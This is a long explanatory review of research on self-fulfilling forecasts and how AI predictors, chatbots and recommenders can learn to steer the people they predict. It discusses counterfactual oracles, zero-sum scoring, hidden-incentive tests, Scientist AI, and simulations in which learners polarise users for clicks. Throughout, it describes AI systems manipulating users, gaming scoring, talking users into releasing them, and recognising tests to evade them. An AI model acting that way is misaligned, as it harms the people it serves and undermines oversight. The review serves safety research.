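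They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes. For each of 1,000 random patterns of influence, they searched for the forecast with the best quadratic score, and the search finished in 948 cases. The average distance between the forecast and the probabilities it caused was 0.100, about what results from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. In a quarter of cases the distance was above 0.138. The correlation between this distance and the strength of the influence was only 0.31, and the location of the self-fulfilling forecast mattered more. These results assume a forecaster that knows exactly how people will react, and real influence may not resemble these random patterns.

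For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as its designer likes, but it penalises mistakes very unevenly. Suppose α is 0.5 and the designer wants errors below one percentage point. A rule built from exponential functions can achieve this, but it penalises a small mistake about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50%. A model trained with such a rule might learn little about events with probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees a small error has this unevenness, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every pattern of influence of a given strength. This limit applies to next-word prediction, which has tens of thousands of possible tokens.

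A forecaster can be honest without an elaborate scoring rule if it fits its forecast to the outcome while treating the outcome as fixed, as retraining does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such methods, including prediction markets in which no single trader has much weight, lead to forecasts that are self-fulfilling or nearly so. Which self-fulfilling forecast these methods reach depends on circumstances such as the starting point, not on how well it scores.

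### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to keep a forecast's influence from affecting its score. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that can only answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle hides a small, random share of its answers from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answers with a proper scoring rule. For every other question, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

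The oracle can thus get a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and in those cases the answer cannot affect the outcome. Its best policy is to forecast what would happen if the answer stayed hidden. Because it doesn't know in advance which answers will be hidden, it makes the same forecasts when people do read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted a design that would be safe even if the oracle were clever enough to talk its users into releasing it. Persuading them would bring it no reward, provided it could not tamper with the automatic scoring.

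One test of the design used a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company made its normal profit if its forecast was hidden, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if it was published. A company with a normal profit of 6 and a published forecast of 6 made 7.8. A self-fulfilling forecast for that company would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. During training, the error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not.

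The published forecasts were wrong by design, and whether that matters depends on the question. An investor who asks for next year's profit gets the wrong number. But *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to use the answer to prevent them, so a useful forecast for them describes what would happen if nobody were warned.

The design also restricts what people can ask. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if doctors test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. Training is slow because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If it hides one answer in a hundred, users must ask a hundred questions for each one it learns from.

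When an oracle's answer is hidden, users also must not look for the answer elsewhere. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's forecast may account for the effects of the second's answer. Rubi and Johannes suggest in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that this would be hard to avoid, because people who want an answer tend to rephrase the question and try again. They also imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if its own answer will be hidden but people will read the other's. If each accounts for the effects of the other's forecast, the two forecasts can settle on a self-fulfilling price, even though neither oracle gains from its own influence.

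Armstrong and O'Rourke's second proposal is to let the oracle choose only from a short list of harmless answers. This limits how it can affect its readers, but it can still predict which stock will rise most and be right because investors then buy that stock.

### Asking about each action separately

A forecast affects events only if someone reacts to it. If the forecaster instead predicts what would happen after each possible reaction, the predictions can still affect which reaction people choose, as in Othman and Sandholm's example, but they can't affect the outcome of any given reaction.

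Chen and colleagues (2011) found that a decision maker can remove this incentive by choosing at random, giving every action some chance, and dividing the adviser's score by the probability of the action taken. The score for an action with a 1% chance is then multiplied by a hundred when that action is taken. This offsets the action's rarity, so the adviser's expected score is the sum of the scores for all the actions, however likely each one is. But the decision maker must sometimes take a terrible action because the random draw selected it. Making such actions very unlikely requires a great deal of training data, since they would hardly ever come up.

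Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) instead let the adviser choose the action and receive a reward in proportion to how well things turn out for the decision maker. This identifies the best action, but someone has to measure how well things turned out. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson's longer account of the research, warns that if the decision maker reports this afterwards, the adviser has a reason to use bribes or threats.

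### Making two predictors compete

Hudson's own solution uses at least two predictors and scores each on how much better it does than the others. With two, each one's score is its log score (or another symmetric, strictly proper score) minus the other's, so the two predictors' scores add up to zero. Making the outcome more certain raises both log scores equally, so the difference doesn't change. A predictor can't control the other's report, so for any given action it still does best by reporting honestly.

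The decision maker must also handle disagreements in a suitable way, for instance by believing the more favourable forecast for each action. In the two-action example, if both predictors are honest about the second action, the scores depend on what they report about the first:

| First predictor's report | Second predictor's report | Action taken | First predictor's score | Second predictor's score |
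|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 50% (true) | First | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% (true) | First | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 20% | Second | 0 | 0 |

A predictor that lies alone loses 0.22 and doesn't change the decision. If both predictors lie, the decision changes, but either one could then gain 0.22 by switching to the truth. The joint lie is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no predictor can gain by changing only its own report.

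Hudson proves that when all the predictors know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium and gets honest forecasts for that action. In the intensive care example, the hospital would give the extra care. Predictors have no incentive to lie about the actions not taken, though some inaccuracy about them can persist. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, and concludes that developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

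The list of actions has to be detailed. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence what the diner orders there. Long lists are manageable because the decision maker can split the actions in half, ask about each half, and repeat with the better one, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions. This method suits a hospital choosing between treatments better than a chatbot, whose users can react to a message in ways nobody could list.

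Zero-sum scoring achieves less for forecasts that are not tied to an action. According to *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, if one predictor publishes its forecast first and the others keep theirs hidden until the outcome, all of them will give the same self-fulfilling forecast where one exists. If there are several, they will have no preference among them. In the bank example, this removes the reward for causing a run but does not favour the 10% forecast.

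The theorem depends on the assumption that the predictors all know the same things. With two equally informed predictors, a decision maker who maximises expected benefit can also average their forecasts, and the theorem still holds. But suppose one predictor knows nothing and says 50% for both actions. If its rival honestly says 50% for the first action and 25% for the second, the averages are 50% and 37.5%, and the decision maker takes the first. If the rival instead says 20% for the first, that average drops to 35%, and the decision maker takes the second. The ignorant predictor's log score is −0.69 either way, so the lie raises its rival's expected net score from 0 to 0.13.

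Hudson looked for a rule that would keep predictors honest when they have different information, and came to doubt that one exists. Two copies of the same model would have the same information, but competition would keep them honest only if each treated the other's report as fixed. Because copies tend to give the same answer, a model could reason that its copy would tell the same lie, and competition would then no longer restrain it.

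Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, generated at random, set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences chose among the actions and was more likely to pick those that looked better. Training accounted for how each forecast would change that choice, so it directly rewarded steering.

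With ordinary scoring, the networks became the most accurate about the actions taken, because they learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Zero-sum scoring raised both kinds of accuracy, and the decision maker's results kept improving. This scoring worked both when a network competed against an identical copy of itself and when random changes inside the network made the two forecasts differ slightly.

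A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed this behaviour faster and more fully than training that stopped rewarding it. Competition between identical forecasts did about as well as removing the reward. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains when the decision maker takes the action on which the forecasts differ. The results held under several changes to the set-up, including a switch to the quadratic score. However, the experiment involved no people, and slight disagreement within one network is a much easier test than real differences in knowledge.

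The method also assumes that predictors can influence the world only through their forecasts. A reader's comment on *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* describes an election that everyone expects Bob to win. A predictor could bribe Bob to drop out, then forecast a win for Alice. Its rivals would all be wrong, so zero-sum scoring would reward the bribe.

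## Whether training on text rewards steering people

Hudson's networks learned to steer because their training took into account how each forecast would change the decision maker's choice. In theory, training a language model on text ignores such effects. People on AI safety forums have argued since 2019 about whether a system trained only to predict could still influence what it predicts.

### The case for worry

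Much of the argument goes back to *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by the AI researcher Abram Demski about a machine built to forecast anything as accurately as possible. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* identifies four problems in the story. The machine's answers shape events, because people buy the stocks it predicts will rise and vote with its forecasts in mind. Its forecasts also become more accurate if the world becomes more regular. The story borrows Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, and the only reason it gives for this outcome is that it would be easy to predict. When forecasters bet against each other, they can instead profit from surprises, by betting on an unlikely event and then causing it. Finally, part of the machine becomes a strategic agent. Training keeps it because its predictions are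 useful, but it sometimes gives a less accurate answer to serve its own goals.

The post then gives real cases. In 2017 an unknown pollster, Delphi Analytica, reported that the singer Kid Rock was ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, a share that would pay a dollar if she won re-election fell from 78 cents to as little as 63. Anyone who knew that the poll was fake could buy at the lower price. The post's one example of pressure towards predictability is governments making people adopt fixed surnames, which made them easier to tax and conscript. But all the cases involve human forecasters, traders or officials, and none shows a trained predictor learning to influence anyone.

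The forum user Yitz imagines developers releasing a chatbot and continuing to train it on fresh text from the internet, with next-word prediction as the only goal. The text comes to include the chatbot's own conversations. From these it learns that some topics and styles make people's words easier to predict, including some that appear only when people are upset. It begins to ask leading questions and vary its tone to bring those topics up. This improves its accuracy, so training reinforces the habit. A much more capable successor might try to control people outright. Hudson raises the worse possibility that an AI might kill people because the dead are easier to predict than the living.

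The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has raised a similar concern about systems trained to predict human preferences. In *My objections to We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Quintin Pope replies that training does not optimise these systems to improve their long-term predictions by making the world easier to predict. If Pope is right, the weak step in Yitz's story is the claim that training reinforces the habit.

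### What next-word training rewards

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains why ordinary training does not reward a model for steering text towards words that are easier to predict. The text exists before the model predicts any of it, and after each prediction the model receives the word that really came next, whatever it predicted. Its predictions therefore cannot change the words that follow.

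For example, suppose that half the replies in a set of transcripts begin with "yes" and half with "no". After "yes" the next word is always "please", and after "no" it is one of four equally likely words. Take a model that has already learned what follows each word, and vary the probability that it gives to "yes":

| Probability given to "yes" | Loss over two words of people's text | Loss over two words of the model's own text |
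|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 3.00 | 0.07 |

On people's text, giving "yes" too high a probability makes the loss worse, because half of the people said no. Next-word training on existing text doesn't score the model on its own writing or give each word credit for the loss on the words after it. The last column shows what the model could gain if training did both.

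Calculus makes the difference precise. Let *q* be a forecast, *p* the probability of the outcome, and *L* the expected loss. If the forecast can affect the outcome, the full effect of a small change in *q* is

d*L*/d*q* = ∂*L*/∂*q* + (∂*L*/∂*p*) × (d*p*/d*q*).

The first term is the gain or loss from predicting better or worse, and the second comes from influencing the outcome. With old text the second term is zero, because nothing the model does can change *p*. With fresh text it may not be zero, so there may be an incentive to steer people, but standard gradient training leaves this term out because it treats every word in the data as given.

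Yitz's chatbot trains on fresh text, so its incentive to steer people is hidden, like that of the chatbot retrained every month. Yitz's conclusion would follow if the developers also did something such as keeping only the conversations that the chatbot predicted well.

### Thinking ahead without steering

People sometimes call language models myopic because they predict one word at a time. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that "myopic" covers three separate properties, and that language models have only one of them.

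Text-predicting models learn to look ahead because training rewards it. For example, working out how a chess opponent will respond several moves later helps a model predict the next move in a game.

Training a model to predict the next word also shapes it to predict later ones. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the calculations for each word can draw on those for earlier words, so training shapes the earlier calculations to be useful later on. A model given "The Eiffel Tower" retrieves facts such as the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is". When capacity is limited, preparing for later words can reduce accuracy on the next one. In informal experiments at the company Conjecture, researchers blocked this preparation in four models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Compared with four ordinary models, the smallest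 one lost little accuracy and the larger ones lost more. The researchers' post about the experiments gives no figures, and they warn readers not to rely heavily on the result.

Language models do have the property of consequence-blind training, which means that they get no reward for the effects of their outputs. A reader's comment on the post shows how this can coexist with the other two properties. Suppose each training text gives a position in the Fibonacci sequence, the number at that position, and the next number. For position 10, these numbers are 55 and 89. Suppose also that the part of the model that predicts the last number is too weak to calculate it. The model could make the calculation easier by writing 55.0000000000034, which hides the preceding Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals. It would then only have to add 55 and 34. But training never teaches this trick, because the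 weak part reads the true text, which says 55, and the extra digits are a mistake.

Consequence-blind training does not make a model's output harmless. A model that has learned to predict con artists' letters can write one that cheats its reader. The manipulation serves the aims of the character the model is imitating, while training rewarded the model only for imitating the character accurately. According to the post, a drawback of this training is that a model that ignores the effects of its own predictions will be miscalibrated wherever those effects are large.

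### Four ways steering could return

Hudson lists four ways a predictor might learn to steer even if its developers never train it on the effects of its forecasts.

The model might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. Developers could build such a search deliberately, or the model could learn to do it internally. A comment on *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* gives an example using beam search, a method that extends many candidate texts at once and discards the least probable. In the example, the search considers a million stories about the future. In each story, an important person consults a second predictor with an excellent record, and the answer varies from story to story. The search discards stories in which the predictor is wrong, because they look implausible. It keeps the stories in which the answer is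 self-fulfilling, even though nobody asked for them.

Steering could also come from selection among models, through population-based training or competition between companies. This is the least speculative route, since Meta and OpenAI already test versions of their chatbots on users and choose between them based on the results, though they don't use prediction loss to choose.

A third possibility is that the model generalises badly. One model might forecast what will happen, while another forecasts whatever will come true once people have read the forecast. Both would give the same answers on historical data and so have the same loss. They would differ only after release, when people can react to the forecasts. Training on old text therefore does not favour the second model, but it cannot rule it out either.

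Developers might also train without gradients. Suppose the sports feed from the earlier example has settled at its stable forecast of 75%, and its developers make small random changes to the forecast and keep any that lower the loss measured after release. If they try 76%, the click rate rises to 75.2% and the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1866, so they keep the change. Further changes would take the forecast to the optimal 83.3%. Gradient training that treats clicks as given would stay at 75% because it leaves out the second term of the formula, which trial and error includes.

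### Whether a predictor must represent itself

A model can choose a forecast because of the forecast's effects only if it represents those effects. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) argues that a predictor would not normally represent itself as special. Its model of the world might include a machine that makes accurate forecasts, but only as one more object. Maxwell compares this with a famous stock analyst who plans to write that a company is overvalued. The analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, and so takes a step that ordinary prediction does not include, looking for something to write that would still be true after publication.

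Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that machine learning tends to favour simple models, and that a model with enough data about itself would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself in its picture of the world, instead of storing that information twice. This would amount to the model identifying itself. Maxwell replied that the training data normally contain nothing about that machinery, and that a file-compression program gets no special advantage when it compresses its own source code. Hubinger answered that the pressure for simplicity applies to the model, whatever the data describe.

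Whether training on text rewards steering people remains unsettled. Hubinger's condition seems easier to meet now than in 2019, because the web contains a lot of writing by and about language models. But even a model that recognised its own predictions would not necessarily choose them for their effects. Recognition would make steering possible, but something else, such as internal search or selection among models, would still have to favour it.

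Lukas Finnveden traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about training. Maxwell had in mind a fixed dataset, while Finnveden had in mind a machine that makes live forecasts and learns from what happens next. He expected such a trial-and-error learner to find self-fulfilling forecasts. The feed example supports his view that the learner would influence what it predicts, although there it would move from the self-fulfilling forecast to one that scores better.

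John_Maxwell offered a prize to the first commenter who could clearly explain how a predictor without self-awareness might go wrong. The winner, a user called Bunthut, imagined a predictor with a crude belief about "the metal box on your desk", which is the predictor itself. It believes that the box always makes the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how well they protect the records, which depends on the forecast they get from the box. The predictor works out that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because the owner will then buy more paper and need more paperclips. It gives that probability, which proves accurate, and so its belief about the box comes true. The story doesn't explain where such a strange belief would come from, but rewarding accuracy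 alone would not remove it.

A predictor can drift towards a self-fulfilling forecast even if it has no beliefs about itself. Vanessa Kosoy showed this in a comment, using an example with two possible outcomes, A and B. If the predictor predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. Its model gives A a fixed probability that doesn't depend on its predictions. It estimates this probability from past outcomes, then predicts A at random with the estimated probability. If it currently predicts A half the time, A happens 49.5% of the time, so its estimate falls slightly and it predicts A slightly less often. Kosoy proves that it ends up predicting B every time.

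This could take a very long time. If the machine keeps all its old data, its estimate of A after *n* rounds falls on average in proportion to *n*⁻⁰·⁰¹, so the number of rounds must grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ to halve the estimate. If the machine learns only from the latest large batch of outcomes, each batch multiplies the estimate by 0.99, so it halves after 69 batches. The drift is also faster if predictions of A fail more often.

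Demski described a version that is closer to how people use chatbots. In it, a person often asks the machine what they will do next, and tends to do what it predicts if they can. This makes their behaviour a little more regular, and the machine learns the new pattern, especially the predictions that worked well as suggestions. The person then becomes more regular still. Demski argued that the person and the machine together carry out an optimisation that neither is attempting alone.

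Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, adds two similar cases. In the first, users might repeat a question while the machine adjusts each answer for how people reacted to the last one, until the answer stops changing. In the second, two machines without self-awareness might respond to each other's forecasts. Maxwell suggests asking for a forecast on the assumption that everyone will ignore both it and the forecasts of any other powerful predictor, and then asking what would happen if people took a particular action. This resembles the counterfactual oracle, but it changes only the question. The oracle's training scored answers that were kept hidden, whereas here users would have to trust the machine to forecast as if the assumption were true.

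### Predicting text that models wrote

The main reply to Yitz assumes that the model could not have affected the text it trains on. This is less true now that about a quarter of crawlable web pages contain AI writing. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* accepts that its argument partly fails for such text, because it is unclear what a model should output when predicting itself. GPT-4 wrote most of that post under the author's direction, so the post is an example of the problem.

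Developers could try to remove model-written text from the training data, but the post's author doubts that this would be enough. A model's output gradually drifts away from anything in its training data, and in the author's experience larger models often detect the difference and begin to write as if they know they are language models. Some commenters had seen the same behavior, while others asked for a reproducible demonstration and did not get one. Developers could instead add more model-written text, chosen to show how an AI should behave, but a model might then treat itself as different from the AIs in the examples.

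A pure text predictor can also produce harmful text by predicting what another AI would write. Suppose a researcher asks it to continue an article headed "How we made AI safe", dated 2045. To predict the article well, the model has to account for the possibility that an AI wrote it. If deceptive AIs seem likely to be common by then, some of the model's best predictions will be deceptive articles. These may mislead the researcher even though training never rewarded the model for misleading anyone.

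The 2045 date also creates a problem if the model's answers can affect what people write before then. Several different answers might each lead to a future that matches it. The loss on old text does not determine which of these futures the model should predict, so its prediction depends on how it generalises.

### Testing for the motive

In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, David Krueger proposes testing language models with a repeated game from his work on hidden incentives. In the game, a system can accept a smaller reward now to get a larger one in the next round. A system trained to care only about the current round should never do this. If it does, it is taking account of how its actions change its future situation.

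The test was designed for learning algorithms, so it is unclear how to tell a finished language model its goal. Developers could explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. Krueger prefers to train the model further on the game, rewarding it only for the current round. If the model still sacrificed current reward for the sake of later rounds, he would consider this fairly strong evidence that it was malign and would advise against releasing it. But a malign model might recognise the test, particularly since its training data probably include the paper that introduced it.

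A commenter objected that a language model might make the sacrifice because it was imitating a person who plans ahead, and that it would then behave just like a model with its own reasons to plan. Another comment suggests testing the model in situations so unlike its training data that simple imitation wouldn't help, such as in an invented language. That would make imitation a less likely explanation, though a model can also apply human habits to unfamiliar material.

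The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If a chatbot manipulates people because it imitates manipulators, better training data should help. If it does so because training favoured the effects of manipulation, better data might not remove the cause, and a more capable model might find new ways to produce those effects.

### A predictor designed to have no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues propose making consequence-blind training an explicit requirement. Their *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes the predictor at the centre of Scientist AI, a design from Bengio's non-profit organisation LawZero. The system would answer questions with probabilities, and would first separate claims from facts in its data. If a website claims that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the system would record that the website made this claim on a certain date.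 It would record only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts.

The predictor then has to explain the records, and one possible explanation of any claim is that it is true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will lead it to estimate what is true instead of copying what people would say, and to treat people's goals as facts to explain instead of adopting them. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed dataset.

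Training must not reward, rank or select a version of the predictor for what its answers cause, or for what someone expects them to cause. This applies to choosing between saved versions as well as to the loss. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as it would any other events. Developers may also record what happened after release and add it to the dataset for a later version. No single round of training would then reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, but retraining over many rounds could still cause slow drift.

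Some questions have several self-fulfilling answers. In the earlier example of a possible bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to a separate program with explicit rules that people can inspect. The program could select the self-fulfilling answer with the lowest risk of harm, and if there isn't a self-fulfilling answer, it can select the one that comes closest. Choosing this way still steers events, but openly, and the people who write the rules have to decide which outcomes are better.

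An example in the paper shows that accurate forecasts can still steer what they predict. An object moves left or right along a line, one step at a time, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right becomes the actual probability. A predictor could bring the object to position 5 by forecasting 75% when it is left of 5 and 25% when it is right of 5, and every forecast would be correct. Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a symmetry condition, under which swapping futures that the starting assumptions treat as equivalent must make no difference. Left and right are equivalent in this example, so a predictor that pulls the object to the right at position −3 must pull it equally to the left at position 3. The predictor then cannot guide the object to 5 from both sides, but it could still guide it to 0, the point of symmetry. Bengio and colleagues require the training process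 to respect this symmetry, but admit that the requirement is strong and difficult to test.

### The safety bound

Their main theorem concerns predictors that pass through training with errors, as any real one would. It states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

The developers specify a harm, such as a loss of human control, and add a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of that harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if its released answers still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing no answers. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training. Training can multiply that share by at most *C* at a given level of loss. If *R* is one in a billion, the probability that training produces a dangerous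 predictor is at most one in a million when *C* is 1,000, but the theorem guarantees nothing when *C* is a billion.

The proof is short because the theorem assumes that a finite *C* exists. The important question is whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because consequence-blind training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, and that *R* should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all of them.

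The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues present the figure only as an illustration. Real mistakes often have a common cause. If one predictor in a thousand had a general blind spot for gradual manipulation, and this blind spot caused all 10,000 mistakes, *R* would be at least one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors coincide with common ones. Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Testers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

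The guarantee also measures risk by the posterior rather than by the truth, so if the data contain too little evidence of a hazard, the predictor and its guardrail may both miss it. Bengio and colleagues must assume that the guardrail would work well enough with a perfect predictor, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to a serious harm. They exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, biased choices of data, and agents built around the predictor, and they leave open what happens when several such predictors interact. Because the theorem is about harms that are very unlikely to happen by chance, it offers little protection against a slow change in how people write or what they believe, which a chatbot might cause without any coordinated error.

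Commercial chatbots do not meet the theorem's conditions. They begin as models that imitate human text, while Bengio and colleagues specify that their predictor should not start from such a model. Companies then train the chatbots with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them, and choose between versions by how users react. Scientist AI is still a set of requirements, and the paper gives no algorithm for separating facts from claims. As an intermediate experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further, with data and an objective like theirs, and checking whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

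## Simulations of learners that can change their users

Researchers can use simulated users to test which kinds of training reward an AI for influencing its users, because they know exactly how the simulated users will react. The results show which training methods would lead an AI to find and exploit a way to influence people if one existed. They are not evidence of how malleable people are, because researchers programmed the simulated users to change.

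### Two tests for a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues designed two tests simple enough that a learner should influence its future data if its training reveals any incentive to do so. A learner passes if it does not influence that data.

In the first test, the learner guesses two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each under squared error. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. If the learner guesses zero for both, the total squared error averages 2 per round. Guessing just over 0.5 for the first number adds 0.25 to its error but removes all the error on the second, so the average total falls to 1.25.

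The second test is the repeated game that Krueger later proposed for language models. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

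Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The training gives no weight to future rewards, so the learner should defect, and cooperation is a warning sign that future rewards are influencing it anyway.

Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Gradient descent on the current round's error did not learn the bad guess, and a standard reinforcement learning method with no weight on the future learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop, which regularly replaced the worst learners with copies of the best. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but learners now often failed both tests. Failures were more common with frequent copying and in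 large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that happens to steer.

One reason is that the outer loop scores learners at the end of an interval of several rounds, by which time a learner that has been cooperating is benefiting from it. But some populations failed even when copying happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was exploiting a correlation between what a learner does now and what it did before. In a population of cooperators, each learner earns 0. If one starts to defect, it earns 0.5 and gets copied. Within a few rounds, though, every defector is facing its own past defections and earning −0.5, so copies of the cooperators replace the defectors.

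The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. In this experiment it counted only immediate rewards and chose actions at random 10% of the time. It still cooperated in 80 to 90% of rounds in three of five runs.

If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the learner would defect. But a learner that tends to repeat its moves gets a skewed sample. Its cooperative moves mostly follow cooperation and earn 0. Its occasional random defections earn 0.5, which raises the average for defecting until the learner switches to it. Its defections then follow earlier defections and earn −0.5 several times in a row, so it switches back. In the runs that failed, the two averages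 stayed close together, at about −0.07.

This failure depended on how the learner started. In each of a larger set of 30 runs, Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started the game as if the learner had just cooperated. Ten of these runs failed. Without that kind of start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The failures under population-based training did not need such a start, so they are the stronger result.

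Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping, which rotates each learner to a different copy of the environment every round. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next occupant, which competes with it to be copied. Rotation reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although populations of ten learners with copying after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run.

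### A simulated news feed

The same paper includes a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article the user will click and puts an article of that type at the top of the page. Two programmed rules then change the audience. Users of the same type as the visitor become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. Their interest in that type of article also rises a little, which stands in for people's tendency to believe claims they have seen before. An audience made up mostly of one type of user is easier to predict.

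Krueger and colleagues trained 20 learners at a time, each with its own copy of the audience. They ran 20 trials with population-based training, which selected for accuracy in predicting clicks, and 20 without. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

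A more accurate recommender might change its audience more, whatever its incentives, because it shows people what they like and they come back. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive once the outer loop has revealed it. But the pattern comes from one artificial environment, and it held only when the audience started out evenly mixed and its make-up changed faster than its interests.

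Rotation did not work here. It slowed learning without an outer loop and did not noticeably reduce the drift with one. The copies of the audience become less alike as the learners change them, so a learner may need to behave differently after moving to a new one. A company that tried to remove the incentive by swapping its chatbots between groups of users could have the same problem.

### Polarising users to win later clicks

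Large platforms do not usually optimise their feeds through population-based training of a small network. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) makes this objection and examines recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a whole session. Such a system is meant to account for how each recommendation affects later clicks. Its designers want it to learn, for example, that a user who has just read about politics may want more politics. But a recommendation can also raise later clicks by changing the user's opinions, and the reward does not distinguish between the two kinds of click.

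Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions to increase later engagement. Under their definition, a recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it chooses differently than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations could not change opinions. This excludes opinion changes that are only side effects. The definition is very hard to apply to a real platform because nobody can train the same system on users whose opinions are fixed.

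In one simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a point for each click. One of the five simulated users, called "strong left", initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The simulation has a built-in rule that seeing a post from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. The rule is loosely based on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

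If each opposing post multiplies that probability by 1.1, seven right-wing posts would raise the strong left user's probability from 40% to the maximum. Following them with 23 left-wing posts would bring the expected total to about 18 clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing posts.

Q-learning learned a strategy of this kind. In the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leanings. It showed them mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter, despite the low click rate, and left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist user, to whom the polarising rule did not apply, got mostly centrist posts. The recommender used the same strategy on politically committed users who had not appeared in training.

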